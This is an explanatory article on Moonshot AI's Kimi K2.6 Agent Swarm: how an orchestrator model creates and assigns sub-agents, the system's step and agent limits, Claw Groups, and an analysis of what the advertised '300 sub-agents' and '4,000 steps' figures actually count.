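# Kimi K2.6 Agent Swarm: how Moonshot AI's system runs up to 300 sub-agents on one task

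## Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and the limits of a single agent

Agent Swarm is a system from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in which one AI agent divides a task, creates sub-agents to work on the parts at the same time, and combines their results. People use it for jobs with many separate parts, such as researching a long list of companies or writing a literature review of dozens of papers. Moonshot introduced it in January 2026 with a model called Kimi K2.5. In April, the company released Kimi K2.6 and a larger version of the swarm, which can use up to 300 sub-agents in a single run. Most of what Moonshot has published about how the swarm works concerns the January version.

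Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, friends from Tsinghua University, founded Moonshot in Beijing in March 2023. Its Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album. Alibaba and Tencent are among its investors, and a funding round in July 2026 valued it at $35 billion. "Kimi" is the name of both its chatbot, launched in October 2023, and the models behind it. The first version's selling point was that it could take in 200,000 Chinese characters in one conversation, far more than most rivals could at the time. Moonshot's case for the swarm, however, starts from the claim that longer inputs are not enough.

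Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a text-only model with a trillion parameters, in July 2025. K2 Thinking added reasoning in November, and K2.5 added the ability to read images, along with Kimi's first agent swarm (Willison, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026).

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

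By itself, such a model only produces text. To do anything else, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. Each request is a tool call. A language model that works in this loop until a task is done is an agent. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), Moonshot's technical report on that model, lists a search engine, a web browser and a Python interpreter as tools in its tests of K2.5 as an agent.

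A step is one action by an agent. The Kimi Team counts tool calls and other interactions with the agent's environment as steps. Most of the swarm's headline numbers are based on step counts.

An agent can only use information that fits in its context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. The window has to hold the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and every web page it has opened. K2.6's window holds 262,144 tokens, very roughly 200,000 English words. That is plenty for a conversation, but an agent that reads web pages for hours can fill it.

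In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In the version the Kimi Team used for K2.5, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. If one of four attempts is right (a score of 1) and three are wrong (0), the average is 0.25, so the right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A simple rule can score the attempts when a task has a checkable answer. For open-ended work, the Kimi Team had other models grade the attempts on qualities such as helpfulness and the right level of detail. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task, which made the method attractive for teaching an agent to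 delegate.

Kimi K2.6 has open weights, which means anyone can download its weights, or trained parameters, and run the model on their own machines. The licence allows largely free use, but a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must visibly credit "Kimi K2.6", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6*.

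### Kimi K2.6 in outline

Moonshot AI released K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The model accepts text, images and video and produces text. The launch post, *Kimi K2.6*, presents it primarily as a coding model, with the swarm as one of several other features.

Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K2.6*, the technical summary that accompanies the download, lists one trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active for each token. The model uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which large parts of the network are divided into parallel blocks called experts, with 384 in each such layer. For every token, a small routing component picks 8 experts, and one further expert works on every token. Only about 3 percent of the parameters are therefore used in any one prediction, so the computation per token is closer to that of a 32-billion-parameter model than to that of a trillion-parameter one. This helps when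 a single request may start hundreds of agents, although all trillion parameters still have to be held in memory.

K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware and models, lists identical figures for the two, including the number of layers and the size of the context window. Since neither the model nor its context window grew, the swarm's growth between January and April must come from further training, changes to the harness, or a higher cap on the number of agents. Moonshot has published little that would distinguish between these explanations.

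### One step at a time

The swarm is a response to a complaint about agents that work alone. *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, Moonshot AI's own post on the system, gives the example of a survey of a hundred companies. Rough arithmetic shows where a single agent runs into trouble with this task.

The simpler problem is time. Suppose each company takes ten steps, including searches, opening pages and a calculation. A survey of a hundred companies then takes a thousand steps, which a single agent does one after another. The length of a step varies a great deal. In one programming task, which the K2.6 launch post describes separately from the swarm, the model made more than 4,000 tool calls over more than 12 hours, or about 11 seconds per call. At that pace, a hundred companies take about three hours and two hundred take six. The Kimi Team calls this linear scaling, since running time grows in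 proportion to the number of steps, and counts Moonshot's own K2 Thinking among the systems that have this problem. Most of the waiting is unnecessary, because the research on one company doesn't depend on what the agent found out about another.

The other half of the problem is memory. If each step adds 3,000 tokens to the context window, a plausible figure for a web page of moderate length, the thousand steps produce three million tokens, more than eleven times what K2.6 can hold. The window fills up by about step 87, when the agent is still on its ninth company.

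When an agent's context window fills up, the harness can free space using what is called context management. It can keep the agent's reasoning but drop all tool results except the latest, replace the history with a summary, or delete the whole history and let the agent continue from the original request, a strategy called "discard-all". Moonshot AI objects that such compression loses information and makes later reasoning worse. In the survey, an agent at company sixty might have one line left about company five. If it then notices that some firms report revenue by calendar year and others by fiscal year, it has to look up company five again to check which one it uses.

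The Kimi Team ran K2.5 as a single agent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Without context management, K2.5 scored 60.6 percent, with any run that overflowed the window counted as a failure. With discard-all, it scored 74.9 percent. The 14-point gap suggests that the window was a real obstacle, but also that a very crude remedy can do much to overcome it, which fits poorly with Moonshot's description of the problem as a "structural ceiling". The 12-hour programming run also suggests that a single agent can work around the limit. Divided among 4,000 tool calls, the window would allow some 65 tokens for each, so the harness must have dropped or compressed older material, and the agent still finished the job.

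In BrowseComp, though, an agent is looking for one obscure fact, so it can lose its whole history, start again and still find it. An agent that starts again partway through a survey of a hundred entries loses the rows it has already filled in. An ordinary agent with a code interpreter could solve much of this memory problem by saving the rows to a file as it goes, but the survey would still take three hours. The argument for many agents is therefore strongest for wide tasks, which have many independent parts, and much weaker for a long chain of steps in which each needs the result of the last.

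### The hundred-line script

Moonshot AI traces the idea to an employee's side project. By its account, the company had just launched Kimi Researcher, a web research agent, in June 2025. A team member who traded stocks as an amateur wondered whether Kimi could collect her market information every day. She wanted it to check the news for broad economic trends, look up how many stocks had hit "limit-up" in the past (the largest rise Chinese exchanges permit in a day), research further if certain conditions held, and then combine the findings.

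She wrote this as a Python program, using if-else statements that specified what the model should do in each case. She stopped at line one hundred and remarked, "I'm hand-coding a multi-agent system."

It probably bothered her that a script of that kind fixes the division of labour in advance. Each new condition needs a new branch, and someone who wanted a survey of a hundred companies instead would have to write another program. The model could already use tools and keep going through long tasks, so the team asked why it should not also decide when to split the work and what each part should be. Moonshot's slogan for the result is "scale out, not just up", meaning running more agents in parallel as well as building larger models.

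The story comes only from a promotional post that Moonshot wrote afterward, and it is tidy, as such stories usually are. Moonshot was also not the only company with the general idea. The Kimi Team's report cites an account by the American company Anthropic, also from 2025, of a research system with several agents. Moonshot makes the more specific claim that its main agent learned through reinforcement learning whether and how to divide a task, whereas a person had to write the branches in the stock script.

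### Releases

Moonshot has replaced its models every few months, and a figure for the swarm means little without the version it belongs to.

- 27 January 2026: Moonshot releases K2.5 and, with it, the first Agent Swarm. The Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* launch post calls the swarm a research preview and gives it a maximum of 100 sub-agents.
- February 2026: The technical report on K2.5 appears, and so does the post with the story of the stock script.
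- 20 April 2026: Moonshot releases K2.6 and raises the maximum to 300 sub-agents.
- 12 June 2026: K2.7-Code follows, a variant of K2.6 for programming. SemiAnalysis gives it the same architecture again.
- July 2026: Moonshot unveils K3, a new and much larger design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* puts it at 2.8 trillion parameters, with a context window of a million tokens, about four times that of K2.6. Moonshot billed it as the largest open-weight system in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). K3 then took over from K2.6 as the model behind the swarm, as the help article Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* records.
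- 23 October 2026: Moonshot announces K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports its largest gains on tasks in which an agent has to carry out a long sequence of actions.

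## How one agent creates and directs the others

One of Moonshot's usual examples for the swarm is a search for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. The task suits the system because the search in one niche doesn't depend on the results from another.

In February 2026, Moonshot AI explained in one sentence that K2.5 did it by researching and defining each niche, then creating 100 sub-agents to search in parallel. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, gives enough detail to fill in most of the rest. An appendix contains the definitions of the orchestrator's tools and its system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's request. The walk-through below relies on both accounts, but its niches and sample instructions are made up.

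### From prompt to table

The orchestrator starts out as an ordinary agent. It can run several web searches at once, open and click through pages, and run code. Its first job is to settle what the 100 niches are, since the user has only given a number. It has to decide, for example, whether "cooking" is a niche or must be narrowed to "Sichuan home cooking", and whether fountain pens and calligraphy are one niche or two. It makes sense to decide this before delegating, because a hundred agents that each picked their own niche would pick many of the same ones.

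The orchestrator then calls a tool named `create_subagent`. The call requires a name for the new agent and a system prompt that defines its role, its abilities and the limits of its job. Here the name might be "youtube_researcher", and the system prompt might instruct the agent to take subscriber counts from the channel's own page and to skip channels that only occasionally cover the niche.

With that call, the orchestrator saves an agent's setup but doesn't start any work. In the tool's definition, the name identifies an "agent configuration" for later reuse.

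The orchestrator starts work with the second tool, `assign_task`, which also takes two pieces of text, the name of a saved agent and a prompt containing the task. The prompt could be "Find the top three YouTube creators in fountain-pen restoration, and give each one's channel name, subscriber count and a short description." According to its definition, the tool passes on nothing else. A sub-agent doesn't receive the user's request or the other 99 niches unless the orchestrator includes them in the prompt. If the user asked for creators who post in English and the orchestrator leaves that out, the results may include creators who post in other languages.

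The orchestrator can make many of these calls at once, and the tool's usage notes encourage it to. It can reuse one saved configuration for all 100 niches or write a separate one for any niche that needs different instructions. For example, a gaming researcher might also have to check whether a creator has moved to another platform.

Each sub-agent now works through its own loop of tool calls. It searches, opens a few channels, perhaps finds that the most popular one stopped posting years ago, and searches again. According to the orchestrator's system prompt, sub-agents can also use the search and browser tools. There is no mention in the prompt of them creating sub-agents of their own, so the hierarchy appears to have only two levels.

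The orchestrator waits while its sub-agents work. The Kimi Team describes a run as a series of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of sub-agents. A stage with sub-agents lasts until the slowest one finishes. If 99 sub-agents finish in two minutes and the hundredth takes ten, the stage takes ten minutes.

When a sub-agent finishes, it returns a single message, and the pages it read stay in its own context window. The orchestrator merges the 100 messages into a table whose columns, according to Moonshot AI's help page, include channel names, subscriber counts and descriptions. It may have to reconcile different number formats, such as "1.2M" and "1,200,000", and duplicate entries, such as a channel on Japanese hand tools listed under both woodworking and knife sharpening. If a sub-agent found only two creators worth listing, the orchestrator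 can send out another to look for a third.

The help page now lists 300 sub-agents for this example. The task is still to find three creators in each of 100 niches, and Moonshot doesn't explain what the extra 200 sub-agents do. Perhaps three search each niche independently, or one searches and two check. One sub-agent per creator would be odd, since it is hard to identify the second most popular channel without finding the first. The swarm described on the page now runs on K3, so it is also unclear which model produced the newer table, and Moonshot doesn't compare that table with the old one.

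### What the orchestrator decides

In its launch post for *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot advertised a swarm "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows", and it has since repeated the claim for K2.6. The system prompt in the K2.5 report largely supports this. It describes the model as an expert in collecting and organising information, instructs it to plan how to finish the task quickly, and lists the tools. It specifies no roles or target number for sub-agents, and it doesn't tell the orchestrator to delegate. The model learned in training to decide whether and when to split the task, how many sub-agents to create and what each should specialise in.

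Moonshot's instructions influence these choices by encouraging the orchestrator to delegate. The prompt stresses speed, and the notes on `assign_task` recommend launching several agents at once "whenever possible".

The harness also sets hard limits. It determines which tools exist, lets each sub-agent send back only one message, and caps the number of steps. In its tests of K2.5, the Kimi Team used different step limits for BrowseComp, WideSearch (a test of collecting many facts from many sources) and an in-house benchmark with jobs such as mass downloads and reading more than 100 documents.

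| Test of K2.5 | Steps for the orchestrator | Steps for each sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15 | 100 |
| WideSearch | 100 | 100 |
| In-house benchmark | 100 | 50 |

Some BrowseComp questions fill a single agent's entire context window, so an orchestrator limited to 15 steps can hardly answer them alone. The limit all but forced it to delegate in that test. On WideSearch, the orchestrator had as many steps as any sub-agent, so it was freer to choose whether to delegate.

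The sub-agents' tools also vary from one use to another. In one demonstration, K2.5's sub-agents worked through 32 videos, totaling 24 hours, of someone playing the game *Black Myth: Wukong* from start to finish. Each sub-agent extracted frames from its part and noted events such as boss fights, and the main agent turned the notes into a web page with a timeline. A search engine and a browser can't extract frames, so these sub-agents must have had more tools than the ones in the search tests.

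These details all come from K2.5. Moonshot AI reused the system prompts from the K2.5 report when it tested K2.6 as an agent with tools. That suggests the two delegation tools carried over too, although Moonshot hasn't published new definitions for them.

Users can make some of the decisions themselves by asking for particular roles. In two of Moonshot's examples, a sceptical investor, a veteran product manager and an ethicist review a product plan, and 20 "writers" continue Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* in different literary styles.

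Liang Bingjian went further in *Multi-Agent 实测*, a test for the Chinese technology news site Leiphone. The prompt asked K2.6 to build a browser-based imitation of Apple's macOS, using several agents and following a fixed order: plan, develop, criticise, pool the criticisms, develop again. K2.6 had to decide how to divide the programming. It first wrote a plan covering the software to use, the folders, how the parts would share data, and the checks the result had to pass. Then it gave the foundations to one agent, the desktop and windows to another, and the built-in apps to a third. Three reviewers examined the code structure, the user experience and the speed, using 7, 32 and 23 tool calls respectively. The imitation ran after 53 minutes and a round of fixes.

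The plan matters more here than it would in the YouTube task. An agent that writes a calculator app needs information about how the windows work, even if another agent handles them, and a shared plan is the easiest way to provide it. The finished page ran on the tester's computer, so the harness was probably a local coding tool and not the Agent Swarm on Moonshot's website. The test is therefore better evidence of how K2.6 divides a job than of how the hosted product behaves.

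### What people confuse it with

A workflow written by a programmer, like the stock-trading employee's script, fixes the agents and their jobs in advance. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models perform as orchestrators, reserves the term "agent swarm" for systems in which the orchestrator creates the sub-agents during the run. Its definition also covers sub-agents that run on different underlying models, but the sub-agents in Kimi's K2.5 tests all ran on K2.5.

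Some systems fix the types of sub-agent in advance but let the model choose among them. The harness in *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation in workplace tasks, offers three types: one that writes files and runs commands, one that only reads, and one that plans. For uniform jobs, such as running the same check on five web pages, the model can use a tool that applies one prompt template to every item on a list.

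The YouTube task would hardly need more than that. Given a list of 100 niches, a programmer could write a short loop that runs the same agent on each. The loop couldn't draw up the list, though, or replace a niche if it had no creators worth naming. Even so, the example is better evidence of the swarm's size than of its skill at dividing work.

A single agent can also do several things at once. Kimi's search tool accepts a batch of queries, so an agent that sends ten gets ten sets of results back together. But all ten land in the same context window, and the same agent has to read them and decide what to do next. A sub-agent does its own reading and makes its own follow-up searches. The orchestrator also uses tool calls to start sub-agents, and it starts a group by making several `assign_task` calls at once. A search call just returns whatever matches the query, but a sub-agent may take 50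 more steps before it replies.

Repeated sampling means running a model on the same question many times. Developers use it to get steadier measurements. For example, the Kimi Team ran K2.5 on the problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, 64 times and averaged the scores. Repeated sampling can also improve answers if the majority answer is used. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five runs will be correct about 68 percent of the time.

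A swarm that gives each niche to one sub-agent gets no such benefit. If each sub-agent has a 95 percent chance of getting its row of the table right, about five of the 100 rows will be wrong, with no repeat runs to outvote them. The orchestrator could use 300 sub-agents for repeated sampling by assigning each niche to three of them.

The panel of expert reviewers is closer to repeated sampling, since every reviewer gets the same product plan and only the role differs. Moonshot AI argues that independent agents can reach different conclusions and that the swarm therefore "avoids groupthink structurally". Separate context windows do keep the reviewers from copying one another, but the reviewers are less independent than five people would be, because they are all the same model with the same gaps in its knowledge. If K2.5's training didn't cover a regulation that would block the product, none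 of the reviewers is likely to mention it from memory, though one might find it in a search.

Each sub-agent is a run of the whole K2.6 model, with all of its experts available. An expert in K2.6's mixture-of-experts design is a block of parameters, with no instructions, tools or task, so it is not a specialist that the orchestrator sends out. The two are easy to confuse, and Leiphone comes close to doing so when it presents the experts as an internal division of labour, with different ones for code, images and planning, and the swarm as the outward form of such abilities. A model without experts could run a swarm just as well, and K2.6 uses its experts even when it answers a simple request without a swarm.

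### Agent teams from other developers

Other agent teams described in 2026 handle these problems differently. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, the orchestrator also creates tasks and waits for the results, but it can read and post on a shared message board. The workers are long-lived processes whose instructions, tools and access to the board change with every assignment, so an agent that has been browsing can later work as a reviewer. The harness is stricter than Moonshot's because it provides the tool for sending the final report only late in the run, and removes it for another round if an audit finds, for instance, a single contradicted point. Pi, one of eleven coding agents whose source code *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines, works on a smaller scale. Its sub-agents are an optional extension that accepts up to eight parallel tasks and runs four at a time,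 and parent and child exchange no messages during a run. Anthropic's Claude Code comes with sub-agents and lets users define their own. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) counts this as evidence about Claude Code's harness, not about how Anthropic trained the model. K2.5 was the only industrial system in the survey's collection whose developer had disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning.

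### When a sub-agent fails

With hundreds of sub-agents, some will fail. A website blocks one of them, another misreads its task, and a third goes round in circles.

According to Moonshot AI's launch post for K2.6, the coordinator in Claw Groups, a separate feature from Agent Swarm, notices when an agent fails or stalls, gives the task to another agent or breaks it into new subtasks, and sees the work through to a final check. The part of the post on Agent Swarm doesn't mention failures. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists reassignment as something the swarm does. That may well be right, since Moonshot calls Claw Groups a new form of the Agent Swarm architecture, but Moonshot hasn't made the claim for the swarm itself. It has also published no figures on how often reassignment happens or works.

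The K2.5 tools give some idea of what the orchestrator can do when a sub-agent fails or stalls. If a sub-agent reports that it found nothing, the orchestrator can call `assign_task` again with a better prompt, or create a new agent with different instructions. A stall is harder to deal with, because neither tool lets the orchestrator check on a running sub-agent, send it a hint or stop it. A sub-agent that repeats the same useless search can therefore continue until it reaches its cap of 50 or 100 steps. One waiting for a page that never loads uses no steps, so only a time limit in the harness would end the wait, and the K2.5 report doesn't describe one.

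Leiphone's test had a milder failure early on, when some software packages failed to install several times because of network errors. K2.6 got around the problem by switching to a new cache folder. That was useful, but any good coding agent working alone might do the same. No agent stalled, and K2.6 didn't have to reassign any tasks.

### Claw Groups

In a swarm, the orchestrator creates the agents it needs. In Claw Groups, which Moonshot released as a research preview with K2.6, the agents already exist and belong to various people. The name comes from OpenClaw, a program for agents that run around the clock on a user's own computer or a server and work across several applications. Each agent in a group may run on a different model and have its own tools, skills and long-term memory. K2.6 coordinates the group, which can also include people, and matches tasks to agents by their skills and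 tools.

Moonshot AI's *Claw Group Chat overview* describes a group chat in which the user sets a name and a goal and picks which agents, or "Claws", should join. Kimi then adds a coordinator called the Conductor, which splits the work into threads and assigns Claws to each one. Each thread has its own context, separate from the main chat, much as a sub-agent has its own context window. The user can also bypass the Conductor by mentioning a Claw by name, which sends the message only to that Claw.

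Standing instructions go into the group rules, which every Claw reads before it starts a task. They can cover the format of reports, sources to avoid, or which Claw does what. The owner can invite other people with a link or a QR code, and guests can bring their own Claws. For example, two colleagues could put together a sales presentation, with one Claw using figures from an office computer and the other using photos from a phone. A swarm on Moonshot's servers could use those files only if someone uploaded them first.

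Moonshot reports that it uses Claw Groups for its own marketing, with agents that specialise in demos, benchmarks, social media and videos. It does not say how much the people involved had to correct.

A Claw Group can include different models even if everyone in it uses Moonshot's own service. According to Moonshot AI's *Deploy OpenClaw in the cloud*, Kimi's Claws run on K2.6 by default, and users can switch them to K3. K2.5's orchestrator was trained for a different job, in which it wrote its sub-agents' instructions and Moonshot chose the models that ran them. A Claw Group's coordinator has to work with whatever agents join, and Moonshot hasn't disclosed whether it trained K2.6 for that.

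### Messages between sub-agents

K2.5's sub-agents could report to the orchestrator but could not communicate directly with one another. In its February 2026 post, Moonshot said its plans included allowing this, along with "dynamic control of parallel width", which presumably means adjusting how many sub-agents run at once.

Moonshot hasn't announced direct communication between the swarm's sub-agents since then. The K2.6 launch post doesn't mention it, and Moonshot AI's product page for K2.6 says only that agents "coordinate more effectively in parallel", which could just as well mean that the orchestrator assigns tasks better. The launch post for the next generation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), describes more than 20 sub-agents analyzing gravitational waves at once but doesn't say whether they exchanged messages. The help page for the K3-powered swarm still describes sub-agents that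 keep their own notes and report key conclusions to the orchestrator.

In the YouTube task, direct communication between sub-agents would help a little. The woodworking and knife-sharpening agents could agree on which of them takes the channel on Japanese hand tools, so the orchestrator wouldn't have to decide afterwards. Direct communication would help more in Leiphone's task, where the agent that builds the apps may discover that it needs something from the agent that builds the windows.

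Direct communication between sub-agents is hard to scale because the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of agents. A swarm of 100 sub-agents has 4,950 pairs, and a swarm of 300 has 44,850. If 300 sub-agents each sent one 200-token note to every other, each would receive about 60,000 tokens, almost a quarter of K2.6's context window, before reading any web pages.

Agents in Claw Groups can already talk to one another. *Kimiim*, a user called forest's file of instructions for agents in Kimi group chats, lets workers start a conversation only if the coordinator has mentioned them together in the same message. One worker may then ask one question, the other may reply once, and both must return control. The file forbids chains in which A asks B and B asks C. These rules are meant to keep agents from responding endlessly. It is unclear whether Moonshot contributed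 to them, but its own help page says that if a Claw won't stop responding, the user can send "/stop" to the main chat.

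## What "300 sub-agents" and "4,000 steps" count

Moonshot describes the size of the K2.6 swarm with two numbers, 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. The first is the maximum number of sub-agents that can work at the same time. The second is best understood as a rough total of the steps all agents take on one task. Moonshot has never formally defined either number, and at least one news outlet has interpreted the 4,000 very differently.

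Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page from the K2.6 period, gives the limit as 300 sub-agent "instances" running at once. An instance is one sub-agent working on one assignment. The orchestrator can start many instances from a single saved configuration, so the 300 sub-agents don't all have to be different specialists.

A task might also use more than 300 sub-agents in total if the K2.6 limit applies only to those running at the same time, because the orchestrator could create them in several waves. In the *Black Myth: Wukong* demonstration in the *Kimi K2.5* technical report, the orchestrator first created 32 sub-agents, one for each video, and when they had finished, it created nine more to cut short clips for the web page. It used 41 sub-agents, but never more than 32 at once.

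### A total for the whole task

The 4,000 figure is less clear. Moonshot AI's launch post for K2.6 describes 300 sub-agents "executing across 4,000 coordinated steps simultaneously". The steps can't all be simultaneous, because 300 agents taking one step at a time can take only 300 at once. The Decoder took the figure to mean 4,000 steps for each sub-agent, which would allow a full swarm 1.2 million steps.

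Moonshot's other descriptions fit a total much better. In its launch post for *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot described a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents working "across up to 1,500 tool calls". Later in the post, it called these 1,500 "coordinated steps", so it evidently uses the two terms for the same thing. The K2.6 help page lists more than 4,000 tool calls "in a single task", and the later version of the page still gives the figure "per task".

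The swarm's limits and speed also make it unlikely that each sub-agent takes 4,000 steps. In the K2.5 tests, no sub-agent could take more than 100 steps, so 4,000 each would be a fortyfold increase that Moonshot never mentioned. At the pace of K2.6's long programming run, 11 seconds a step, each sub-agent would need about 12 hours, but Moonshot promises the table of YouTube creators in minutes.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* also treats the 4,000 steps as a total, which it defines as the sum of all sub-agents' tool calls. It uses K2.6 as an example to warn against multiplying a reported total by the number of agents. The software company Verdent, in its guide to the swarm, says the figure is "not a per-agent limit". Both readings seem to rely on Moonshot's public statements, so their agreement isn't new evidence.

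The number could also measure elapsed work, though this seems unlikely. The Kimi Team does measure elapsed work in "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each stage. K2.5's limits on BrowseComp, 15 steps for the orchestrator and 100 for each sub-agent, multiply to 1,500, the same as its tool-call figure. But "tool calls" would be a strange name for a measure that leaves out most of them. The figures also don't match for K2.6. According to its help page, the main agent still oversees 15 steps, so each stage would need a sub-agent that took about 267 steps to reach 4,000.

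Even as a total, 4,000 may not be a hard limit. The K2.6 help page gives both "up to 4,000" steps and "more than 4,000" tool calls. Moonshot AI was similarly inconsistent about K2.5, saying in January that its swarm could make up to 1,500 tool calls and in February that it could make "over 1,500". Perhaps these are rounded figures for the largest runs the company had seen. The K2.5 report gives no step limit for the swarm as a whole, and the 1,500 figure doesn't follow from the limits for individual agents, which on BrowseComp would have let 100 sub-agents take 10,000 steps between them.

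### About 13 steps each

From K2.5 to K2.6, the maximum number of sub-agents tripled, while the number of steps grew about 2.7 times. The average for a full swarm therefore fell from 15 steps per sub-agent to about 13.

A smaller swarm has more steps to go round. The table divides each total evenly among the sub-agents and ignores the orchestrator's own steps.

| Sub-agents | Average steps each, K2.5 | Average steps each, K2.6 |
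|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75 | 200 |
| 40 | 38 | 100 |
| 100 | 15 | 40 |
| 300 | above the maximum | 13 |

With 100 sub-agents, K2.6 could thus give each one 40 steps, compared with 15 on K2.5, though the harness may not let the agents use the whole total. Moonshot has published no step limit for a single K2.6 sub-agent. If the old maximum of 100 steps still applies, a sub-agent could not take the 200 steps shown in the top row.

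Thirteen steps are enough for a simple lookup. A sub-agent researching one YouTube niche could run three searches, open nine channel pages and do one calculation. Even if each step added 3,000 tokens, they would fill only about 15 percent of its context window. Thirteen steps may not be enough for a hard BrowseComp question, where the limit is 100 steps per sub-agent.

A sub-agent with a limit of 100 steps may finish in 12, and the Kimi Team hasn't published how many steps its sub-agents typically used. A swarm of 300 sub-agents couldn't use 100 steps each, because that would take 30,000 steps, and the advertised total of 4,000 is enough for only 40 sub-agents at that rate. The split could be uneven, with 280 sub-agents using 10 steps each and the other 20 using 60 each.

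The averages depend on what counts as a step. In the K2.5 report's formula for critical steps, starting a group of sub-agents typically counts as one step for the orchestrator, although each sub-agent needs its own `assign_task` call. If Moonshot's 4,000 tool calls include 300 of those, the average drops to about 12 per sub-agent.

Steps also differ greatly in size, and each sub-agent counts as one no matter how much work it does. In the *Wukong* demonstration, the orchestrator gave a clip-cutting sub-agent the exact command to run, so its job took hardly more than one step. The sub-agent that handled the game's prologue extracted 82 frames and described what happened in them.

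### The coding run in Zig

The swarm's 4,000 steps are separate from the more than 4,000 tool calls that K2.6's launch post reports for the 12-hour programming run. In that run, K2.6 installed a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on a Mac and wrote the software to run it in Zig, a little-used programming language. Over 14 rounds of changes, K2.6 raised the small model's speed from about 15 tokens per second to about 193, about 20 percent faster than in LM Studio, a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

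Moonshot presents this under long-horizon coding and mentions no sub-agents. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* also treats it as a coding test. The Decoder's article gives both figures within a few paragraphs of each other, which may have led people to attribute 4,000 steps to each agent.

The two figures describe almost opposite ways of working. In the Zig run, K2.6 had to measure how fast one version was before it could decide what to change in the next, so much of the work had to be done in sequence. A full swarm runs 300 short sequences in parallel. At 11 seconds a step, 4,000 consecutive steps take about 12 hours. Split equally among 300 agents, they would take about two and a half minutes, not counting the orchestrator's work. No real task divides that evenly, and the Zig project would hardly divide at all.

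Tool calls are a poor guide to time even within coding. In another run from the same post, K2.6 spent 13 hours speeding up exchange-core, an open-source program that matches buy and sell orders in financial markets. It made just over 1,000 tool calls, or one every 47 seconds. (It also changed more than 4,000 lines of code, so the post has a third 4,000 for readers to mix up.)

### How many sub-agents real runs use

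Most published runs use far fewer than 300 sub-agents. The smallest used five, according to *Kimmy K2.6 Agent Swarm Launches Web Agency in 40 Minutes*, which is only a short summary of a user's test. The sub-agents collected details of 20 notaries around Toronto, and the run produced a landing page for each notary, along with sales emails.

Moonshot's own examples are larger, and the number of sub-agents usually matches the number of items in the request. The examples include 20 sub-agents for 20 literary styles and 32 for 32 videos. K2.6 also used 100 sub-agents to find 100 suitable jobs for someone looking for work in California, and produced a tailored résumé for each job. With one sub-agent per item, the higher maximum matters only when a task has more than 100 items.

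The orchestrator doesn't always choose the number of sub-agents without guidance, either. While reasoning about the 32 *Wukong* videos, K2.5 referred to a file of standing instructions that recommended parallel sub-agents for any video of 25 megabytes or more, and all 32 were larger than that.

The YouTube search is the only example that reaches 300 sub-agents, and Moonshot's account of it is inconsistent. The K2.6 help page gives the number as 300 in its description of the example, but as 100 in the caption below it and in the page's introduction, which assigns one sub-agent to each niche. A 300-agent run may well have taken place, but this page is weak evidence for it.

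Using more sub-agents doesn't guarantee a faster result. *SwarmBench* tested ten models as orchestrators in the same harness, with the same pool of models for the sub-agents. K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once on average, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the largest speedup over the time the same work would have taken in sequence, with only a moderate number of agents. K2.5's speedup was no better than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes such gaps to waiting and repeated work. K2.5 wasn't working under the conditions it was trained for, because the orchestrator in this harness, unlike in Moonshot's, couldn't use tools itself and had to choose a model for each sub-agent. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat 300 as a measure of performance.

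### From K2.5 to K2.6

K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5, and Moonshot AI says in the model card that developers can deploy it the same way. Apart from the higher numbers, Moonshot's main claim for the new swarm is that it better coordinates agents doing different kinds of work. Some might search widely while others study one topic in depth, or some might analyse documents while others write. A single run can deliver files in several formats.

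K2.5 could already create sub-agents with different roles, so the advance claimed for K2.6 is one of degree, and Moonshot hasn't published a test of it. The K2.6 swarm scored higher on BrowseComp than the K2.5 swarm, but K2.6 working alone also outscored K2.5 working alone, so the improvement could come entirely from a better model. In its notes on the K2.6 tests, Moonshot doesn't give the number of sub-agents used or the swarm's step limits, which it did list for K2.5.

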